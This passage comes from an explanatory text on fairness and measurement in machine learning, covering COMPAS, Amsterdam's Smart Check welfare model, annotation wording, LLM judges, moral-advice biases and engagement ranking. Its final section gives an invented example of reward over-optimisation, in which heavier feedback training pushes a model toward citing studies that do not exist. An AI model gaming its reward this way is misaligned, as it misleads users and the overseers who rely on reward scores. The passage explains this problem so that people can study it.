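| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe relied on the last row, where the difference is small. Black and white defendants with the same score also reoffended at similar rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

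Both sides' figures could be correct because the two groups had different base rates. Chouldechova calculated that if 59% of higher-risk ratings were correct in both groups, lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants would raise Black defendants' false negative rate to about 70%.

Northpointe called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica accepted that a higher arrest rate would lead to more high scores, but argued that this did not make the tool fair to defendants. A judge wants to know how often a higher-risk rating is right, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely they are to get one by mistake. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the same system could be unbiased from the judge's point of view and biased from the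 defendant's.

How much the gap matters depends on what the court does with the rating. Suppose a higher-risk rating led to a year in jail and a low rating to none. Among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would then spend an average of 5.4 months in jail and white defendants 2.8 months. If the rating instead led to drug treatment or help finding work, the same gap would mean that more Black defendants received help.

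ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk rating, after controlling for criminal history, age, sex and later reoffending. This suggests that the base rates do not explain the whole gap. But the comparison included only a few of the more than 100 factors COMPAS uses, so it does not show whether the remaining difference is unfair.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in how ProPublica built its dataset inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the positive predictive value (PPV), on which Northpointe relied, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

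### The case against equal error rates

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. Even if a court knew everyone's exact risk and applied the same cutoff to all, error rates would depend on how risk is distributed in each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Suppose a court detains anyone with at least a 50% chance of reoffending, and every defendant's risk is either 60% or 20%. In group A, 50 of 100 defendants have the higher risk, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. The court therefore detains 50 people in group A, of whom 20 would not have reoffended, and 20 people in group B, of whom eight would not have. In total, 60 people in group A and 72 in group B would not reoffend, so the false positive rates are 33% and 11%, even though the court used accurate risks and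 the same standard for everyone.

To raise group B's rate to 33%, the court would have to detain another 20 defendants from that group, each with only a 20% risk. Lowering group A's rate to 11% would mean releasing about 33 people who each have a 60% risk, and around 20 of them would reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so many of the additional victims would probably come from the group the constraint was meant to protect.

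Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated these harms using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County. They trained their own model to predict arrests for violent crime and assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants.

| Constraint | Detained people who would otherwise go free | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
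| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

Without any constraint, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants. A court could reasonably accept some additional crime to reduce such a large gap. The calculation also assumes that detaining any defendant does the same social harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining Black defendants might do more, which could justify different cutoffs.

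Better predictions can reduce the conflict. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proposes a measure of infra-marginality and proves that, within a certain margin, more accurate classifiers have less of it. A court that finds a large gap in error rates might therefore look for better information about defendants before imposing a fairness constraint.

Sometimes group membership is useful information. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A court that treated the score as equivalent for both sexes would detain some women while releasing riskier men. Wisconsin therefore uses separate tools for men and women, although another popular fairness criterion forbids any use of protected characteristics such as sex.

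Calibration has weaknesses too, because calibrated scores can be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races, 20% of defendants will reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk of at least 30%. He uses criminal records to divide Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. He ignores the records of white defendants and scores them all at 20%. Every score is calibrated, but the only people he detains are the Black defendants with a 40% risk. Banks could discriminate in a similar way by judging applicants on their neighbourhood and ignoring their income and credit history.

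A more basic objection is that calibration compares scores with recorded outcomes, which can suffer from label bias, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. COMPAS's scores match arrests, but the police records from 16 states showed that arrests can misrepresent differences in offending between groups, even for violent crime. False positive rates depend on the same records, so label bias is no reason to prefer them to calibration.

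### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to apply a fairness criterion to decisions about welfare. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the attempt in June 2025. City officials had good reason to be careful, because an earlier national system for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

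In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworkers who decided which welfare applications needed further investigation. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and more than half of the investigations into new applications found no wrongdoing. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Officials expected to save €2.4 million a year.

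Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It used 15 features, such as assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, but not nationality, sex or age. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement, so they could reflect past investigators' prejudices. More than half of the training examples were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

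The city then had to choose a fairness criterion. These are the figures for its first model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

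The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

Wrongly flagging the same share of each group can still leave their false positive rates unequal. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants in the data needed investigating. If those proportions held and the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

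The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch people.

To correct the model, developers changed how much each training example counted. In general terms, training then minimises

Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ

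where errorᵢ is the model's error on applicant i and wᵢ is that applicant's weight. Among applications labelled investigation-worthy, developers gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other applications they did the reverse. This weakened the association between non-Western nationality and the label, even though nationality was not a feature.

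In tests, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal after reweighting. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. Reweighting also couldn't show whether non-Western applicants had really made more errors or whether investigators had judged them more harshly.

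### The pilot and the objections

The city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that people with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a difference the city had not examined.

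Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the cutoff too low, which is plausible because the training data contained far more investigation-worthy cases than ordinary applications do. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since few people in each group were wrongly flagged among the 1,600 applications. The outside analysis is also limited because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself. It also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

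The project team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had opposed the project since officials presented it in 2021. The city removed age and several other variables at the council's urging. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, saying that it affected people's fundamental rights. The council also considered the model disproportionate, because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, even if a model caught 80% of fraudulent applications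 and wrongly flagged only 10% of honest ones, four in five of the applications it flagged would be honest.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. He also questioned whether a city should use data about people's past behaviour to judge what they will do. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected to the decision to stop it because applications went back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the council had always said so.

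The city has promised a report on bias among caseworkers but has postponed it several times. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still includes a claim from before the pilot ended that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

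De Zwart has suggested that the city could instead use such a model to look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A false positive would then lead to an unnecessary offer of help rather than an unnecessary investigation.

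## How the wording and format of a question change the labels

Amsterdam's developers could change how much each training example counted, but the labels still came from somebody's judgement of whether an application was "investigation-worthy". If the city had instead asked whether each applicant had left a bank account off the form, it might have had different labels for the same files, and so a different model. Researchers have measured how the question affects the labels by asking different questions about the same items.

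### Facts and rule violations

Suppose a social media company bans obscene language and wants a model to find comments that break the rule. It could ask annotators whether each comment breaks the rule, or it could ask whether each comment contains obscene language and let a computer apply the rule. The second method looks more objective, and the company could reuse the labels if it changed its rules. Logically, both methods should give the same result.

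Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether the wording and format of a question change the labels. They wrote four fictional rules based on real ones and collected 2,000 items for each. An item breaks a rule if it has any of three features.

| Rule | Items | Forbidden features |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code for an office or school | Photographs of clothes | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
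| School meal policy | Photographs of meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pet code for a block of flats | Photographs of dogs | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive |
| Forum guidelines | Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The factual labels come from annotators who never saw the rule. They marked each feature as present or absent, and the researchers counted a violation if an annotator marked at least one as present. The normative labels are the verdicts of another group, who read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group labelled every item, and nobody worked in both groups for the same rule.

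The factual labels produced more violations under all four rules. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Annotators also noticed 11 of the 12 features less often when they were judging a violation. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 38% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals that people disagreed about most, but for only 3.5% of the comments.

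A gap of this size can decide many borderline cases. For example, a school might ban any meal that at least half of annotators consider a violation. If 60% consider a meal a violation under the factual question and 45% do under the normative one, the school will ban it only if it asked the factual question.

Part of the gap could come from how the researchers combined the features, because an annotator who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. With a 10% chance of a mistake on each, a harmless item would be labelled a violation 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). This cannot explain the whole gap, because the annotators who judged violations also marked individual features less often.

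Annotators who know the rule also know the setting, and a skirt that looks ordinary at a party may look short in an office. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore told a third group what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", but the gap remained. For comments, the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. The researchers also checked whether annotators were reacting to gain or loss wording, as people do in the disease problem, but asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether annotators gave their verdict before or after marking the features. These two checks used only part of the data, so they could have missed small effects.

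The researchers suggest that annotators gave the benefit of the doubt. Misdescribing a photograph harms nobody, while wrongly finding a violation could harm someone. The threshold formula for hiring, F / (F + M), shows how this could work. Suppose an annotator is 60% sure that a dog looks aggressive. If both errors seem equally bad, the threshold is one half and the annotator says yes. If wrongly banning a dog seems twice as bad as wrongly admitting one, the threshold is two thirds and the same annotator finds no violation. This is a hypothesis, because the study did not measure how sure annotators were or how bad they thought each mistake would be.

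### What models learn from each kind of label

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them on new items with normative labels. Under every rule, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. On average, using factual labels reduced accuracy as much as randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

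This comparison treats annotators' verdicts as the right answers, and a model trained on factual labels would presumably look better in a test that used factual labels. A school that wants every fried meal off the menu might prefer such a model, because annotators who let borderline meals through are not applying the rule as the school wrote it. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should establish the facts before they judge, and point out that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting their factual findings. But if a company claims that its model decides as human moderators would, it needs to test the model on moderators' verdicts. If a full set of verdicts costs too much, the company can collect enough for a test and perhaps some more to adjust a model trained on factual labels.

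The size of the gap in practice is uncertain. The researchers chose items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so their data probably contain more borderline cases than a real forum or canteen would. The annotators were also crowdworkers applying invented rules, and their answers had no real consequences. Real consequences might make moderators even more lenient, while training and appeals might make them more consistent.

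### Ratings and comparisons

Developers of language models have to choose a format for their questions as well as the wording. They can ask annotators to rate each answer separately, perhaps from 1 to 7, or to compare two answers and pick the better one. Each format leads to a different objective for the reward model. For ratings, engineers can rescale each rating a to lie between 0 and 1 and minimise

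(s(r) − a)²

where r is the answer's reward and s(r) = 1 / (1 + e^−r), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For comparisons, they minimise

−log s(r_A − r_B)

where A is the answer that the annotator preferred. This second objective needs a winner, so engineers usually leave out pairs that annotators called equal.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and direct comparisons of the same answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The feedback came from people and from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model. To compare the formats, they converted each pair of ratings into a winner or a tie. The converted ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons in nearly 60% of cases, for both people and the model. The table divides these cases by type.

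| Result for a pair of answers | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Equal ratings, but a winner in the comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Different ratings, but a tie in the comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The formats produced opposite winners in only about one pair in seven for people and one in eleven for the model, so most of the disagreements involved a tie in one format. Equal ratings are common on a seven-point scale, especially when about 80% of answers score above 4, as they did here.

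People also disagree with each other when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the combined verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the people's column of the table the same way gives about 63% agreement between formats. This rough comparison suggests that switching formats may cause little more disagreement than switching annotators.

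Training models on the labels gave better evidence of a format effect. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. From 64 answers that Alpaca had written to the same request, each reward model chose the answer it scored highest. People compared the chosen answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers instead of comparing them, the reward model trained on comparisons no longer had an advantage. It raised the win rate by 4.3 percentage points, while the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.

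A developer who tested with comparisons would conclude that comparisons made much better training data, while one who tested with ratings would see almost no difference. The test used 553 requests, so much of the six-point lead could be due to chance. But the same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5-Turbo did the judging and when the researchers changed the training method.

In one of the study's examples, a different answer won under each format. Annotators who saw both answers together preferred the second, which was dense with information, and found the first dull. Annotators who rated the answers separately marked the second down heavily because it was dense and did not seem to follow the instructions. They gave the first an average rating because it partly followed them.

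Suppose the first answer in such a pair has an average rating of 4 and the second 3, but two thirds of annotators prefer the second when they see both. A reward model fitted to the ratings will score the first answer higher. One fitted to the comparisons will score the second higher by about 0.7, the difference that corresponds to a two-thirds chance of being preferred. If this pattern held over many requests, the ratings-based model would give higher scores to a plain chatbot that follows instructions, and the comparison-based model to one that includes more information.

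This study does not show which format is easier to sway with padding or polish. According to its abstract, people tended to rate dense answers higher and to favour accuracy in comparisons, which is the opposite of the example. Across the whole dataset, the answers that won comparisons were not longer on average than those that lost, but the researchers had capped every answer at 128 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room for padding.

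### When more than one answer is reasonable

Annotators may disagree because a question has more than one defensible answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes, ambiguity and vagueness. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context, for example if annotators can't tell whether a comment is a joke between friends. It is vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

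A model judge is a language model that grades answers in place of people. To choose one, developers usually have several people rate a set of answers, treat the most common rating as correct, and pick the judge that agrees with it most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can select the wrong judge if people have to give a single rating when several are reasonable.

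In the following invented example, 100 people say whether a single comment is toxic, and two model judges each answer 100 times. They may mark both answers as reasonable in the first three columns but must choose one in the last.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Choose "toxic" if forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Judge 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
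| Judge 2 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30 |

Judge 1 matches people exactly on which answers are reasonable. But when both answers are reasonable and only one can be chosen, people choose "not toxic" and judge 1 chooses "toxic", so its forced choices look badly wrong. Judge 2's forced choices match people's perfectly, so the usual method would select judge 2. Seventy people could reasonably call this comment toxic, so a platform that hides any comment at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should hide it, but only judge 1 would do so.

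Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices are not enough to work out which answers people consider reasonable when there are more combinations of reasonable answers than options to choose from. A question with two options, "toxic" and "not toxic", has three combinations, because an annotator may consider both answers reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it when both answers are reasonable, solves the problem. Alternatively, annotators could select every answer they consider reasonable.

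In simulations, judges selected using one rating per item with a "maybe" option were as good as those selected using three ratings per item without that option. Forced choices also affected the selection of judges more than careless ratings did, even when annotators made mistakes 30% of the time. This is probably because careless ratings make every judge look worse by a similar amount, whereas forced choices affect judges differently.

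The researchers also compared five commercial models on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments also used in the study of facts and rules. Annotators had given only one answer each, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, the best judge was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the same decision as people on 61% of comments, compared with 6% for Mistral Small. If 30% would have, Mistral Small was best with 84%, compared with 55% for Sonnet. The usual method chose Sonnet under both assumptions, although under the second it agreed with people 34% less often than Mistral Small did.

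Mistral Small's figure rises to 100% if 40% of those annotators would have accepted "toxic". A judge that called nearly every comment toxic could produce this pattern, because more comments count as toxic as the assumed share increases. The result therefore supports asking annotators which labels they would accept more than it supports using Mistral Small. The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the comparison to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It finds that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one selected when raters can mark every reasonable answer.

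### Order, scale and labels

Model judges also respond to details that should make no difference, such as which answer comes first. To guard against this, Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Turbo each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its preference flipped. The model's comparisons ended in ties 47% of the time, compared with 31% for people, but the researchers do not report how many of the model's ties came from flips.

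A model may also use a rating scale differently from people. In the same study, people gave a large share of answers the maximum rating of 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave it to fewer than 5% and mostly chose 5 or 6. A developer who combined the two sets of ratings would treat a 6 from the model as worse than a 7 from a person, even though both might mean that the answer was very good.

Even an identical question can get different answers. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier had model judges score the same texts several times and found the scores inconsistent, and in the worst case almost arbitrary. A single score from such a judge is weak evidence that one answer is better than another.

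Small changes in layout can matter too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier studies of language models' moral preferences. They found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's choices, and that the way earlier researchers had presented the options had biased the results. They concluded that the earlier findings could not be upheld.

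### Moral advice and the answer "no"

People increasingly ask language models for moral advice, and rewording the question can reverse the advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to realistic dilemmas with people's. Its first experiment used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In the others, which set a rule against better overall consequences, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

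In a second experiment, with 490 people, the researchers varied the wording of the question but kept the physical action the same. All the models except OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, but people did not. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the biases appeared across models, prompting methods and types of dilemma.

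Someone who discovers that a colleague is falsifying safety records could ask "Should I report my colleague?" or "Should I stay silent?" A consistent adviser who answers "no" to one must answer "yes" to the other. A model biased towards "no" may answer "no" to both, advising silence in response to the first question and reporting in response to the second.

The example also shows why researchers need both wordings to measure omission bias. With the first wording, a preference for inaction and a preference for "no" both lead to silence, so researchers could not tell them apart using that wording alone. With the second, a preference for inaction still leads to silence, but a preference for "no" leads to speaking up. Suppose a model advises silence 80% of the time with the first wording and 50% with the second. The average is 65%, and the wording moves the advice 15 percentage points either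 way. The remaining preference for silence may reflect an omission bias or a considered view about how to treat colleagues. Researchers can use the human answers to check whether the model leans further towards inaction than people do.

These results may not apply to current assistants. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. GPT-4o's different behaviour also suggests that the preference for "no" depends on how developers train a model, so the experiment would need to be repeated with each new one. Automated tests make this easier. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) built a system that generates such tests and used 30,000 of them to examine 20 models for 30 cognitive biases.

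*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) tested two newer models, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet, on dilemmas worded exactly as people had seen them in earlier studies. The identical wording makes the comparison direct, but a model may react to the order or labels of the options in ways that people do not, so the researchers checked for these effects separately.

The content of a dilemma, as well as its grammar, can change a model's answer. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced ethical dilemmas about people with different protected characteristics. The models' preferences depended partly on whether the scenario involved protecting or harming someone. Choosing whom to save is morally different from choosing whom to harm, so a model that changes its answer is not necessarily inconsistent. But a developer cannot use one scenario to measure how a model values different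 groups in general.

### What averaging, reordering and clearer instructions can fix

Developers can collect more answers, change the order and write better instructions, and each of these helps with some of the problems.

Averaging removes random variation. For an average of n independent answers,

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n.

If half of all people would call an item a violation, the share in a sample of 20 will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and the share in a sample of 500 by about 2. Larger samples reduce this random error, but they don't remove a bias such as the gap between factual and normative labels, which remained with 20 answers per item and would have remained with 500. Averaging works well for the unstable scores that Haldar and Hockenmaier found, and it matters for people's ratings too. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, decisions based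 on one rating per item differed from those of the whole population for 30% of items, and collecting three ratings improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested. But averaging hides whether people disagree or are unsure, so developers should keep the individual answers.

Showing the judge every pair in both orders cancels a preference for the first or second position, but it doubles the number of questions and may produce many ties. A judge that always chose the first answer would tie every pair, which would be useless for training. Developers can also swap the labels "(A)" and "(B)" to cancel a preference for either one. Asking a moral question in both directions and averaging the results cancels a preference for the word "no" but leaves any omission bias in place. People who ask a chatbot for advice usually ask once, in their own words, so they don't get these protections.

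Clearer instructions work best when annotators lack information. Telling them where a comment appeared, for example, may settle whether it was a joke. But factual and normative labels still differed when annotators were told the purpose of the task. Very detailed guidelines can have the same limitation. Balagopalan and colleagues discuss earlier work by Röttger and colleagues, which contrasts asking annotators for their own view of what is hateful with asking them to apply a platform's detailed definition. Both versions ask what a text contains, not whether it breaks a rule. Instructions can settle a principled disagreement only if the developer decides who is right and tells the annotators. The labels will then agree more closely, but they will record the developer's opinion.

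A "maybe" option is a different kind of remedy because it lets annotators report uncertainty that the original question made them hide. It works only if they use it as instructed, but some may choose it to avoid thinking about hard cases.

Whether to ask about facts or violations, and whether to collect ratings or comparisons, depends on how people will use the model. These methods can't settle either choice. If a forum will use the model to delete comments, annotators should probably judge whether each comment should be deleted. If a chatbot's users will see one answer at a time, rating answers separately is closer to their experience than comparing them, although comparisons may be easier for annotators when a request is complicated. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset or model disclose the exact question annotators were asked, so that others can judge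 whether it matches the decision they have in mind.

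## Optimising for clicks, approval and test scores

Many systems learn from things people do anyway, such as replying to a post or giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, rather than from annotators' answers to a question written by a developer. These signals are plentiful and cost little to collect, so engineers can easily build an objective around them. But training then favours whatever raises the score, whether or not it benefits people.

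### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to react to each one. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, including whether the user would reply, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In simplified form, such a ranking gives each post

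score = Σ (weight of reaction × predicted probability of reaction).

Suppose a platform ranks posts by giving a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. A post with a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.52, so it ranks higher, even if all the replies are angry.

Twitter's own experiments showed that people spent more time on the site with this kind of ranking than with a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues tested whether users also preferred it by asking them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. For comparison, they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, since someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets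 under any ranking. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

Tweets in the engagement feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average engagement tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The engagement feed was also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading its tweets, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

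Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Participants rated the engagement feed slightly higher than the chronological one overall (by 0.06), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but a poor one for political tweets.

The researchers then built a third feed from the same 20 or so tweets, keeping the ten that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. However, nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new feed's effect on how people felt about the two sides was also not significantly different.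 Asking users what they want might therefore give them a calmer but more one-sided feed.

This drawback may be avoidable. Many tweets tied because people could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", and the researchers first broke ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostile tweets became much rarer without any increase in tweets from the reader's own side. A platform would also have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, and might find civil posts from the other side that users would be glad to read.

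The Twitter study measured people's feelings straight after they read each tweet, and these feelings may not last. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months. But that experiment could not show what happens if people learn to write angrier posts because those posts reach more readers. The participants in the Twitter study were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

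Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined the feeds of 715 American users of X. They labelled the basic human values expressed in posts and analysed how these related to each post's rank in the feed. They trace the mismatch between feeds and users' values to conflicts within engagement itself. If they are right, predicting engagement more accurately would not fix the mismatch.

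Platforms earn money from advertising, so they have a reason to keep an objective that holds people's attention. But changing that objective may hurt their business less than this suggests. In an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, moving hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how often they liked and shared posts. Experts from seven large platforms also agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay.

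### The objective behind feedback training

Chatbot developers optimise for approval more directly. As described earlier, a reward model learns to predict which answers annotators prefer, and its scores depend partly on whether they rated or compared answers. The developers then look for a language model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer, r is the reward and π₀ is the model before this stage of training. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one:

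KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))].

The average is over answers from the new model. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that the old one rarely gave. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the old model, just as it did for unequal error rates in the fairness penalty.

The ideal solution has a simple form. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

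π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ).

Training therefore shifts probability towards answers with high rewards, and a smaller λ shifts it further. This helps if the reward is accurate. If the reward model overrates some rare kind of answer, training with a small λ will make that kind common.

In an invented example, 89% of a model's answers to medical questions are vague, 10% are sound, and 1% cite studies that do not exist. Their true quality is 0, 1 and −1 respectively, but the reward model scores them 0, 2 and 3 because annotators were impressed by the citations and did not check them.

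| Penalty λ | Vague | Sound | Invented studies | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 1.14 | 0.29 |
| 1/2 | 9% | 53% | 39% | 2.22 | 0.14 |
| 1/3 | 1% | 33% | 66% | 2.65 | −0.33 |

Light training mostly replaces vague answers with sound ones, so quality rises. Once few vague answers remain, stronger training mostly replaces sound answers with ones that cite invented studies, and quality falls. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was still improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

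### How far a reward can be pushed

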